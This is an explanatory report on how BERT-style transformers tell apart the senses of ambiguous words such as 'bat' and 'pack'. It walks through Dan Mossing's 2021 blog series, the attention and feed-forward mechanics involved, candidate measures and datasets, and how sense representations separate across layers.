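# How BERT-style transformers tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words: the search for a circuit-level explanation

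## Homonyms, BERT and the goal of a circuit-level explanation

Many words have more than one meaning. "Bat" can be a flying mammal or a club for hitting a ball, and readers use the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant, usually without noticing the ambiguity. A computer program that processes text has to resolve the same ambiguity, because it receives "bat" as the same entry in a list whichever meaning the writer had in mind. One such program is BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018. It is an early example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. BERT starts with the same numbers for "bat" whether the sentence is about caves or baseball, but a few layers later the numbers differ.

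Researchers understand only parts of how BERT separates the meanings of a homonym. In April 2021, Dan Mossing, a systems neuroscientist, began a series of blog posts with *Untangling homonym representations in BERT*, hoping to explain the process down to the components that carry it out. He measured how far the meanings separate, but the series ended before he explained the mechanism. Nobody appears to have published a complete account for BERT since.

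BERT is old for its field, but people still use models of its type heavily. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 million downloads of the standard version in March 2025. According to *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026), such models find the documents that chatbots draw on, filter training data for larger models and score outputs during reinforcement learning. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) attributes their continued use to low running costs and high quality for their size.

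### Kinds of ambiguity

A homonym is a word form with two or more unrelated meanings, such as "bat". A polysemous word has several related meanings. For example, "lamb" is an animal and its meat, and both faces and rivers have a "mouth". Each meaning of either kind of word is called a sense. The distinction is blurry, since relatedness comes in degrees and speakers often see no link between senses that share a history. Pronunciation is irrelevant for a network that takes in only text. "Row" (a line of seats) and "row" (a quarrel) are the same input even though they sound different, while "see" and "sea" are different inputs.

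This division is independent of part of speech. The main example in Mossing's *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2* is "pack", a verb in "to pack one's bags" and a noun in "a pack of wild dogs". Mossing calls these homonyms. A strict linguist might object, because the verb and the noun share an origin (one packs things into a pack). "Stalk" is a better example, because the part of a plant is unrelated to following someone. "Stem" can be ambiguous even as a verb, since problems stem from a cause and a government stems the flow of goods.

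These distinctions affect what we would learn from a circuit-level explanation. To tell the noun "pack" from the verb, a network needs little more than grammar. An "a" just before the word points to the noun, and a "to" before it or an object after it points to the verb. A mechanism that detects these signs would work equally well for thousands of other English words, so finding it would teach us something about how BERT handles grammar but little about how it handles meaning. The two senses of "bat", however, are both countable nouns that fit the same slots in a sentence. To tell them apart, the network must have stored the fact that caves go with the animal and innings with the piece of sports equipment.

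Polysemous words such as "lamb" pose a different problem. Much of what is true of one sense is also true of the other, so it may be right for a network to represent them similarly, and there may be no clear choice between them to trace. The best words to study are therefore true homonyms whose senses share a part of speech. Mossing started with the easier case of distinguishing nouns from verbs and planned to work towards finer distinctions.

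### One sentence through BERT-Base

The first example in Mossing's data was "Come on, pack it up!", a line from a corpus of film and television subtitles. It is short enough to follow through BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and is the smaller of the two versions that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes.

First, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones come apart, so that "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". The example gives seven tokens, counting the comma and the exclamation mark, and BERT adds a special marker at the front and a separator at the end. Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers, from a lookup table. "Pack" gets the same vector every time. To this BERT adds a second learned vector that stands for the token's position, and a third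 that shows which of two passages the token belongs to. (BERT can take in passages in pairs.)

At this point the vector for "pack" reflects the word's spelling and its position in the line, but nothing about its neighbours. Mossing found that position did not help tell the verb from the noun, though it might have helped a little, since a command can open with the verb while the noun rarely comes first.

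The vectors now pass through 12 layers of identical design. Each layer gives every token a new list of 768 numbers, called its hidden vector. A layer has two parts, which BERT takes almost unchanged from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. One part is a set of 12 attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. The other is a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately.

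An attention head works as follows. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ in the sequence, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

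$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Dividing by the square root of 64 keeps the scores moderate. Very large scores would give nearly all the weight to a single token and make the head hard to train. If $i$ is "pack" and "it" has the largest weight, then most of the head's contribution to "pack" is the value vector of "it".

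A fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the result back into 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two properties of this arithmetic that make heads easier to study. First, the 12 heads of a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so one can study each head's contribution separately. Second, each head's computation has two separable parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head copies from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies.

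The feed-forward layer has a simpler formula:

$$\operatorname{FFN}(x) = W_2\, g(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, one for each of the layer's neurons. The function $g$ suppresses negative values. Vaswani and colleagues used a sharp cut-off at zero, and BERT uses a smoother curve called GELU. $W_2$ then reduces the result to 768 numbers. Each row of $W_1$ can be read as a pattern that one neuron responds to, and the matching column of $W_2$ as what that neuron adds to the token's vector when it responds.

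Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what was there already (a residual connection), and a normalisation step follows:

$$y = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(x + \operatorname{Attention}(x)), \qquad x' = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(y + \operatorname{FFN}(y))$$

LayerNorm shifts the numbers in a vector to an average of zero, scales them to a standard spread, and then applies a learned adjustment. Elhage and colleagues call the running total that passes through the layers the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which all components pass information. Their description suits models that normalise a copy of the total before it enters each component. BERT normalises the total itself, twice per layer, so its hidden vectors are not plain sums of the outputs of its heads and neurons. Calculating how much each component contributes therefore requires accounting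 for 24 rescalings.

Only attention moves information between token positions, which narrows the search for a circuit. The feed-forward layer and the normalisation process each token separately. Suppose two sentences differ only in the cue, the word or words that settle which sense of the ambiguous word is meant, and the ambiguous word (the target word) has the same position in both. The target word's starting vectors are then identical in the two sentences, so any later difference at that position must have come in through an attention head.

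The cue might also affect the target word indirectly, by changing a third token in layer 2 that then changes the target word in layer 5. The network has 144 attention heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so there are many possible routes, and the architecture alone is not enough to determine which of them BERT uses.

### Training on masked words

No one taught BERT a list of senses. Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, mostly by having it fill in gaps. For each stretch of text, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the remaining 10% alone. With "hairy" as the chosen token, "my dog is hairy" usually becomes "my dog is" plus a mask, sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes stays as it was. In all three cases the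 network has to produce the original word. An output layer turns the final hidden vector at that position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the right one. (A second task, judging whether one passage really followed another in the source, ran alongside.)

Nothing in the input marks which visible words are genuine or which count towards the score. Devlin and colleagues argue that the random and unchanged words therefore force the network to keep a context-dependent representation of every token.

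That explains why the vector for a visible "bat" should depend on its surroundings, but not fully why it should come to represent one sense. When "bat" is among the chosen tokens and the procedure has left it unchanged, the right answer is "bat" in either sense, so telling the senses apart helps little. The stronger reason to separate them probably comes from predicting masked words elsewhere in the sentence. In "he swung the bat and missed the" followed by a mask, a vector for "bat" that already represents the club helps the model predict "ball". Devlin and colleagues did not test this. If it is right, training shaped the disambiguation of a word partly because it improves predictions at other positions, and a full explanation would have to trace where information about the sense goes after it reaches the target word, as well as where it came from.

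### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This takes only a small change to the formula. A decoder sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. Decoders learn to predict the next word, and attending to later tokens would reveal it.

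For ambiguous words, the difference between decoders and encoders is large. Compare "the bat flew off" with "the bat snapped". In a decoder, the hidden vector for "bat" is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the cue comes after it. Any disambiguation has to happen at "flew" or "snapped" or later. In an encoder, it can happen at "bat" itself. So a mechanism found in a decoder is only a hypothesis about BERT, however similar the components are.

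Devlin and colleagues tested how much attention in both directions helps by training a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data as a two-way version, leaving out the second training task in both. The two were nearly level on judging the sentiment of a sentence, at 92.1 for the left-to-right version and 92.6 for the two-way one. The left-to-right version scored only 77.8 against 87.9 on marking the answer to a question within a passage, and it fell almost as far behind on recognising paraphrases. Finding an answer in a passage depends on the vectors of individual tokens, which in a left-to-right model lack all the context to their right. The vector of an ambiguous word in such a model likewise lacks any cue that comes after the word.

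Weller and colleagues have since made a fairer comparison possible by releasing pairs of encoder and decoder models in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same training data, size and layout, and differ only in the direction of attention and the training task. Tracing one homonym through both models in a pair, which has yet to be done, would show how much of the mechanism depends on those differences.

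### What a circuit is

The word "circuit" came into this research from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and proposed that such networks can be understood through features and the connections between them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity that represents one property, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights that link them. In one example, simple curve detectors feed a more elaborate one in a later layer. The positive weights between them follow the shape of the curve, so one can more or less work out the method by inspecting the weights.

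For language models, the parts of the graph are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers or neurons. The definition of a circuit is also stricter. Northeastern's *Week 8*, a page from a university course on the subject, defines it as "a minimal, faithful subgraph of the network that implements a specific behavior". Careful tests are needed to show that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts, and faithful, meaning that it behaves like the full model when run on its own.

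A circuit-level explanation is a much stronger result than a finding that some piece of information is present in the network. Researchers usually show presence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the hidden vectors. If a probe can tell from the vector for "pack" after layer 5 whether the word is a noun or a verb, the information is there, but the probe doesn't show which heads put it there or whether layers 6 to 12 use it. In Mossing's results, a linear classifier could sort the nouns from the verbs perfectly using only the raw input vectors of "pack" and its two neighbours, before BERT had done any processing. A good probe score can therefore reflect information already available in the sentence as much as what the network has computed.

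The best recent example of a finished circuit is one that Mossing helped to produce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small decoders on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it explains each step from input to output. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces.

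A circuit in BERT will not be this simple. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in ordinary models of similar ability, and BERT is an ordinary model. But the example shows that an explanation of how BERT handles homonyms should identify the heads that carry the cue to the target word, what they copy, and how the rest of the network turns that into one sense.

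### How Mossing set the goal

Mossing came to the problem from the study of vision. His first post, of 16 April 2021, cites research on how brains and image networks come to recognise objects. Photographs of different objects can be nearly alike pixel by pixel, while photographs of the same object can be very different. Representations of different objects move apart, and those of the same object draw together, across successive layers of image networks and successive areas of the mouse visual cortex. Mossing asked whether transformers do something similar with sequences of words and, if so, by what mechanisms.

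The second post, *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 1*, followed on 29 April and states the larger goal of explaining the circuits a transformer uses to parse ambiguous language, particularly homonyms. It illustrates the analogy with a toy case about birds and planes. A white bird may be closer in raw pixels to a white plane than to a black bird, so a network that labels birds and planes has to "untangle" the two categories from differences in colour. With homonyms the problem is reversed, because the network should treat nearly identical inputs differently. If the analogy holds, the uses of a homonym should start in one cluster and separate into two, one for each meaning.

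The analogy is fruitful and gave Mossing a way to measure the effect, but it hides a difference that matters for the mechanism. A picture of a white bird already contains everything that makes it a bird, so the network only has to rearrange that information, whereas the input vector for "bat" contains nothing about which meaning is intended. The network has to get that information from other words before it can untangle the meanings. Attention is therefore the first place to look in a transformer, and the vision research has no obvious counterpart to attention.

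The third post, dated 9 June 2021, applied the measurements to BERT-Base. Mossing described it as "just the phenomenology" and promised that the next posts would cover the mechanisms and finer distinctions, such as the one between the two verbs spelled "stem". The stored copy of the site has no later post in the series.

Whatever the reason the work stopped, the tools to continue it barely existed that summer. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that no project on language models was yet comparable to the circuits work on images. They began with toy transformers that had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, while BERT-Base has twelve of each type. Mossing went on to lead the interpretability team at OpenAI, according to MATS's profile page *Dan Mossing*.

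The sparse models of 2025 come from that later period, and their tasks are all in Python. One task resembles working out the meaning of a homonym. A variable named "current" may hold a set or a string, depending on an earlier line, and the model has to continue the code differently in each case. Gao and colleagues traced the solution to two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and the second uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

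## Which behaviour shows that the model has chosen a meaning

To search for a circuit, researchers first have to choose the output that the circuit should explain. This was easy for the sparse Python models, because they either produced the matching quotation mark or didn't. BERT has no comparable output for a word's sense, since its vocabulary has only one entry for "bat".

To tell which meaning BERT has chosen, researchers have to measure something that depends on the ambiguous word's sense. BERT's prediction at the word's own position isn't enough, because when "bat" is visible, the right output there is "bat" in either sense. Masking the word doesn't help, since the input then contains no ambiguous word to resolve. If BERT fills the gap in "he swung the ___" with "bat", it has predicted a word from its surroundings.

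### Four indirect measures

The cheapest measure is the distance between hidden vectors. Take the vectors for "bat" after the same layer in two sentences, $u$ and $v$, and compute their cosine distance:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If BERT separates the senses, "bat" in "He saw a furry bat" should be closer to "bat" in "He saw a fruit bat" than to "bat" in "He saw a wooden bat". *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) found this pattern on average across 112 words. The measure needs little or no training, which can be an advantage. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) used BERT-Base vectors to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A cut-off on cosine distance was right 65.4% of the time, while a small neural network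 trained on the same vectors was right 60.2% of the time.

But a hidden vector reflects much more than the sense of its word. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, wrote sets of sentences such as "We're going to the airport by coach", replacing "coach" with "bus" in one version and "bicycle" in another. The best models generally distinguished the senses of a homonym, but they gave similar vectors to words with different meanings in similar sentences. Two vectors may therefore be close because their sentences are similar, or far apart because the topic has changed.

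A probe is trained on examples labelled by sense, so it can learn to disregard the irrelevant parts of the vector. But attention may copy a trace of "wooden" into the vector for "bat", and a probe trained only on "wooden bat" and "hungry bat" can classify every example correctly by detecting that trace. Training the probe on some cues and testing it on others, such as "baseball" and "fruit", is fairer. Even then, later layers may not use the information the probe detects.

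A method similar to the probe averages the vectors of labelled examples for each sense, then assigns each new use of the word to the sense with the nearest average. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro et al., 2020) tested this method with BERT-Base on 20 ambiguous nouns and reported 94.0% accuracy. FastText, a much simpler program that classifies a sentence from the average of its word vectors, reached 93.8% without computing any contextual vector for the ambiguous noun. BERT clearly outperformed FastText only when every sense counted equally, however rare, with a score of 94.5 against 84.9.

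Researchers can also fine-tune BERT, which means training a classifier on top of it and letting the training change BERT's own parameters. This gives the model the output it lacked, and Loureiro and colleagues reached 97.4% with this method. But the extra training may also build the mechanism that the researcher then discovers. Across the 20 nouns, the scores of fine-tuned BERT-Base correlated at only 0.60 with the nearest-average scores of the same model, while the nearest-average scores of BERT-Base and the larger BERT correlated above 0.9. Most of these scores are near 100%, so the correlations depend on small differences, but they suggest that fine-tuning tests something different from what the original BERT does.

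The last measure is BERT's prediction for a masked word near the ambiguous one. It doesn't change the parameters and uses the output BERT was trained to produce, so it is the most natural starting point for finding a circuit.

### The running example

The following pair of sentences is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The blank stands for BERT's mask symbol.

- The wooden bat was ___.
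- The hungry bat was ___.

Clubs break and animals sleep, so the score compares the probabilities of "broken" and "asleep" in the blank. For a sentence $s$, the log-odds are

$$L(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{broken} \mid s)}{P(\text{asleep} \mid s)}$$

A positive score favours the club and a negative one the animal. Suppose that after "wooden" BERT gives "broken" 4% and "asleep" 0.1%. The score is then $\log 40$, or about 3.7. If the figures after "hungry" are 0.2% and 3%, the score is about −2.7. The effect of changing the cue is the difference:

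$$\Delta = L(\text{wooden}) - L(\text{hungry}) \approx 6.4$$

The log-odds depend only on how the two words compare, so it doesn't matter that both may be far less probable than "huge" or "old". Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's also removes any constant preference, such as BERT favouring "broken" in both sentences because it is a more common word. Two answer words are still too few, and a real experiment would use several for each sense, such as "cracked" and "varnished" against "alive" and "injured".

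The sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the cue. "Bat" is in the same position in both, as long as the tokenizer keeps "wooden" and "hungry" as single tokens.

### The route that bypasses the ambiguous word

A good score on this example doesn't prove that BERT disambiguated "bat", because an attention head at the masked position can copy information straight from "wooden" or "hungry". Wooden things can break, and hungry things are alive and sometimes asleep, whether or not they are bats. BERT could therefore produce the whole difference of 6.4 while leaving the vector for "bat" completely ambiguous.

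There is good evidence that models take such shortcuts when a task allows it. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on several tests of word meaning, once with the full sentences and once with the target word masked. They measured how far the context alone could take the model:

$$\text{context bias} = \frac{M_C - M_L}{M_{\text{Full}} - M_L}$$

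Here $M_{\text{Full}}$ is the score on full sentences, $M_C$ is the score with the target word masked, and $M_L$ is the score of a model that is given no words and learns only how common each answer is. If these were 70, 68 and 50, the bias would be 0.9, meaning that the context alone provides 90% of the improvement over $M_L$ that the full sentence provides. On the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, BERT's bias was close to 1.

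One example pairs "a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "the breed of tulip", where the correct answer is that the meanings differ. People gave that answer when they could see "breed". When it was hidden, they guessed "type" and judged the meanings to be the same. BERT answered "different" whether "breed" was visible, masked or replaced with "type". In general, people relied on context alone much less than BERT did, and they did much better when they saw both the word and its context.

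These results show that a model can score well while relying very little on the ambiguous word. The models were fine-tuned, however, so the results do not establish what the original BERT does with "bat".

To estimate the size of the problem, we can replace "bat" with a word that fits both cues but doesn't have two senses to choose between, such as "thing". If "The wooden thing was ___" and "The hungry thing was ___" differed by 5, only 1.4 of the original 6.4 would be attributable to "bat".

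It also helps to choose a cue that would favour different words on its own. In "The fruit bat was ___", the direct influence of "fruit" on the masked position should favour "ripe" or "rotten". If "asleep" becomes likely instead, "bat" must have contributed. But BERT might still combine "fruit" and "bat" only at the masked position, without settling the meaning at "bat" itself. Distinguishing these possibilities requires intervening in the network, for instance through activation patching, which here would give "bat" the hidden vector it had in the other sentence while leaving the cue in place.

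### Datasets and what their labels mean

Although one pair of sentences can explain a method, researchers need many ambiguous words to test it. The table lists five collections they use. SemCor is the usual training set for systems that assign senses to words, and its labels come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The subtitle homonyms, which Mossing used, come from Rice and colleagues (2018).

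| Dataset | Contents | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| SemCor | Running text from the Brown Corpus | Annotators matched words to WordNet senses |
| Word-in-Context (WiC) | 7,466 pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb | "Same" if a dictionary gives both sentences as examples of one sense, otherwise "different" |
| CoarseWSD-20 | 33,566 Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns with 53 senses | The article that the noun links to |
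| RAW-C | 672 pairs of short sentences for 112 nouns and verbs | Two dictionaries for the senses, 77 participants for ratings of relatedness |
| Subtitle homonyms | 50,000 lines of film and television subtitles for 533 homonyms | Human raters sorted the lines by meaning |

WordNet makes very fine distinctions. It has 41 senses for the verb "run", and Loureiro and colleagues counted twelve that denote some kind of motion. It also separates a week that starts on Sunday from any period of seven days. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three lexicographers reviewed 363 test items on which language models' answers differed from the WordNet label. They changed 211 of the labels and removed 56 items as undecidable. SemCor has similar problems. When Philippov and colleagues had newer models relabel it and retrained older systems on the result,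 those systems scored several points higher on test sets that the relabelling had not changed. SemCor is a useful source of natural sentences for a study of homonyms, but only after someone merges the finest senses and checks the labels.

Current models disambiguate words very well. Philippov and colleagues gave each model the sentences from the corrected 4,861-item test and asked it to choose from the ambiguous word's WordNet senses. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 95.6% of the time, and the scores of Claude Fable 5 (95.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.9%) did not differ significantly from that. After the researchers merged closely related senses, all three scored between 98.6% and 98.7%. BEM, a 2020 system built on BERT, scored 79.7% on the fine senses and 91.0% on the merged ones. Choosing from a list is easier than naming the sense unaided, so these figures are upper limits. Most of the remaining errors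 involve distinctions that experts also find hard to agree on.

WiC leaves out the finest distinctions because Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet or belonged to the same broad category. People agreed with the labels on 80% of the remaining pairs, against 57% in a sample of the removed ones. Even so, the pairs labelled "different" often involve related senses, such as the bed of a river and the bed one sleeps in.

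The task also doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give an example with "club" in *WiC is Not WSD*. A model answered "different" because one sentence was about a social club and the other about a decision-making body, but the human label was "same" because both are organised groups. When they gave six open models a list of candidate senses with each pair, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.0% on coarse distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the information in the definitions. But a wrong answer on WiC can mean that the model understood both sentences and divided the word's senses differently from the human label.

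CoarseWSD-20 has the clearest senses. People got at least 96% right on 18 of its nouns, all except "bass" and "club". Its long, varied sentences are well suited to training a probe, but they make it hard to isolate a cue. The subtitle lines are closer to everyday speech, and because raters sorted them by meaning, they show how often each meaning occurs. In *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2*, however, Mossing labelled the "pack" lines as noun or verb himself.

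RAW-C is the best fit for circuit work. Each word has four sentences, two for each sense, and usually only one word changes between them. For "bat", the changing word is "fruit" or "furry" for the animal and "wooden" or "baseball" for the club. Trott and Bergen called a word a homonym if dictionaries gave its meanings separate entries, and polysemous if they listed both under one entry. Participants rated how related the word's two uses were in each pair of sentences, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median was 4 for two uses of one sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different senses of a homonym, so the ratings support the dictionaries' division.

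The dataset has two drawbacks for this purpose. Only 38 of its 112 words are homonyms. Also, nothing follows the ambiguous word in sentences like "He saw a furry bat", so a test that masks a neighbouring word would need an added continuation, such as "which was ___".

### Controls

In RAW-C the cue comes directly before the ambiguous noun, so an attention head that always attends to the previous token will look specialised in finding cues. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of the Pythia decoders, Rivière and Trott (2025) dealt with this by subtracting each head's average attention to the previous token and by separating the cue from the noun with a filler, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere". With BERT one can also put the cue after the noun, where a decoder could not use it when processing the noun, as in "The bat with the wooden handle was ___".

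The ambiguous word should keep the same part of speech across sentences, unlike "pack", but the cue's part of speech should vary. Rivière and Trott also wrote sentences in which a verb determines the meaning, such as "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". A component that responds to adjective cues but not verb cues may be part of the mechanism but can't be all of it.

When one sense is much more frequent than another, a poor method can look excellent. CoarseWSD-20 has 2,806 test sentences for "pitcher" as the baseball player and 13 for the container, so a program that always answers "player" is right 99.5% of the time. FastText scored 99.6% on this word, but only 61.5 when both senses counted equally. The same problem can affect the running example. If BERT treats "bat" as a club by default, adding "wooden" may change almost nothing while "hungry" changes a lot. Scoring "The bat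 was ___" as well would show which meaning is the default. The subtitle data and the ratings of sense dominance in RAW-C indicate which meaning people would expect, though BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, where the frequencies may differ.

BERT splits words that are missing from its vocabulary into several pieces. About 22% of the test pairs in WiC had at least one such target word, and Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados averaged the vectors of its pieces. Averaging is good enough for measuring distances, but in an experiment that swaps vectors between sentences, an extra piece puts every later token out of alignment. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, kept only the WiC pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2, which left 1,112. GPT-2 and BERT split words differently, so a study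 of BERT would have to repeat the selection with its tokenizer, and check the cues and answer words too.

Testing several cues for the same sense shows whether a proposed circuit responds to the sense or to one particular word. If it works for "wooden" but fails for "aluminium" and "baseball", it detects only the word "wooden". Synonyms of the ambiguous word allow another test. Garcia's sentences replace "coach" with "bus" in one sense and "trainer" in the other, so one can check whether the vector for "coach" moves towards the right synonym.

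Finally, the same measurements need repeating with unambiguous words, as in "The wooden chair was ___" and "The hungry dog was ___". This exposes the direct route from cue to mask and shows which components are specific to ambiguity. A head that carries "wooden" to "bat" may well carry "wooden" to "chair" too, because combining adjectives with nouns is also useful when the noun is unambiguous. In that case the attention heads would be general-purpose, and any processing specific to homonyms would have to happen after the cue reaches the noun.

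## How the meanings of a word separate from layer to layer

If BERT resolves the meaning of "bat" in the word's own vector, the vectors for the club and the animal must move apart somewhere between the lookup table and the last layer. Researchers have measured this separation in several ways since 2019. The results show roughly which layers a circuit would have to involve, but they differ on where the separation is greatest.

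### The first maps of word senses

The earliest evidence came from plots of word vectors. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and ran them through BERT-Base. They then reduced the word's vectors from 768 dimensions to two with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours close, and plotted them. On the map for "die", three meanings form distinct clusters, and the points within one cluster are roughly ordered by how many people died.

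Coenen and colleagues then checked this impression by assigning each test word to the sense with the nearest average vector, using the labelled examples in SemCor. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, against 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, and accuracy rose steadily through the layers. They also trained a linear map that compressed the vectors while pulling different senses apart. With 128 dimensions, the trained map scored 71.2. A random map of the same size did nearly as well, at 69.6, because random maps roughly preserve distances. Only the 1.6-point difference supports the idea that BERT keeps word senses in a small subspace of their own.

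Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) found in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* that some word senses form separate clusters in BERT, but hardly any do in Flair, another language model of the time. They also noticed that a word's nearest neighbours in BERT could distinguish its senses by part of speech, although BERT had not been explicitly trained to recognise parts of speech.

A cluster on such a map may come from the plotting method or from a shared phrase rather than from the word's meaning. In a case study from *LayerFlow* (2025), UMAP showed three clusters for "strike" in the middle layers of BERT. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which they vary most, did not show these clusters in the same vectors. For "cell", PCA tended to produce small groups of occurrences that shared a phrase, such as "of cell block". Comparing layers requires a measure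 that works on the full vectors.

### Mossing's two measures

Mossing used two such measures. One corresponds to a learner that has many labelled examples of the noun "pack" and the verb "pack", and the other to a learner that has one example of each.

For the first situation he used logistic regression, a classifier that computes the probability that an occurrence with vector $x$ is a verb:

$$P(\text{verb} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

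Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, which together define a flat boundary between the classes. Mossing trained the classifier on half of the occurrences and tested it on the other half. He measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which this report calls the regression measure. It equals the probability that a random verb gets a higher score than a random noun, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

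In the second situation, the learner has seen one noun occurrence and one verb occurrence and must classify a third. The simplest rule is to give it the class of the nearer example. This is also a linear classifier, with its boundary halfway between the two examples. The distance measure is the probability that this rule is right, averaged over all choices of the three occurrences.

Trying every such triplet would be tedious, but *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 1* derives a shortcut. Fix the third occurrence, $x$. Let $p_x$ be the distribution of its distances to the other members of its own class, and $q_x$ the distribution of its distances to members of the other class. The rule succeeds when a distance drawn from $p_x$ is smaller than one drawn from $q_x$:

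$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \int_0^\infty q_x(t) \left[ \int_0^t p_x(s)\, ds \right] dt$$

Now consider a different task, in which one has to pick out the members of $x$'s class using only their distance from $x$. Accept everything closer than some threshold $t$. The share of true members accepted is $Y(t) = \int_0^t p_x(s)\, ds$, and the share of non-members accepted is $X(t) = \int_0^t q_x(s)\, ds$. Raising the threshold from zero moves the point $(X, Y)$ along a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. Since $dX = q_x(t)\, dt$,

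$$\text{AUROC}(x) = \int_0^1 Y \, dX = \int_0^\infty q_x(t) \left[ \int_0^t p_x(s)\, ds \right] dt$$

This is the same expression as before, so the distance measure is the AUROC for separating within-class from between-class distances, averaged over all occurrences. One can compute it from a table of pairwise distances without training anything.

The two measures can differ widely. For example, suppose each vector is a single number, with two nouns at 0 and 2 and two verbs at 3 and 7.

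| Occurrence | Distance to its own class | Distances to the other class | Share of comparisons in which its own class is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun at 0 | 2 | 3 and 7 | 1 |
| Noun at 2 | 2 | 1 and 5 | 0.5 |
| Verb at 3 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Verb at 7 | 4 | 7 and 5 | 1 |

The last column averages 0.625, not far above chance, even though a threshold at 2.5 separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly. The verb at 3 is closer to both nouns than to the other verb. If the verbs were at 13 and 17 instead, the distance measure would rise to 1, but a threshold would separate the classes no better than it does now.

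The distance measure thus depends on how much of the variation between vectors reflects the distinction being measured. In Mossing's example, a network might separate birds from planes perfectly and still represent colour strongly. A learner who saw only a black bird and a white plane might then mistake colour for the difference that matters. If the network had discarded colour, the learner could use any bird and any plane as examples.

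### Results for "pack" and four other words

*Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2* applies both measures to BERT-Base, starting with the vectors that enter the first layer. For "pack" alone, these vectors differ only because the word appears at different positions in the line. Both measures are about 0.5.

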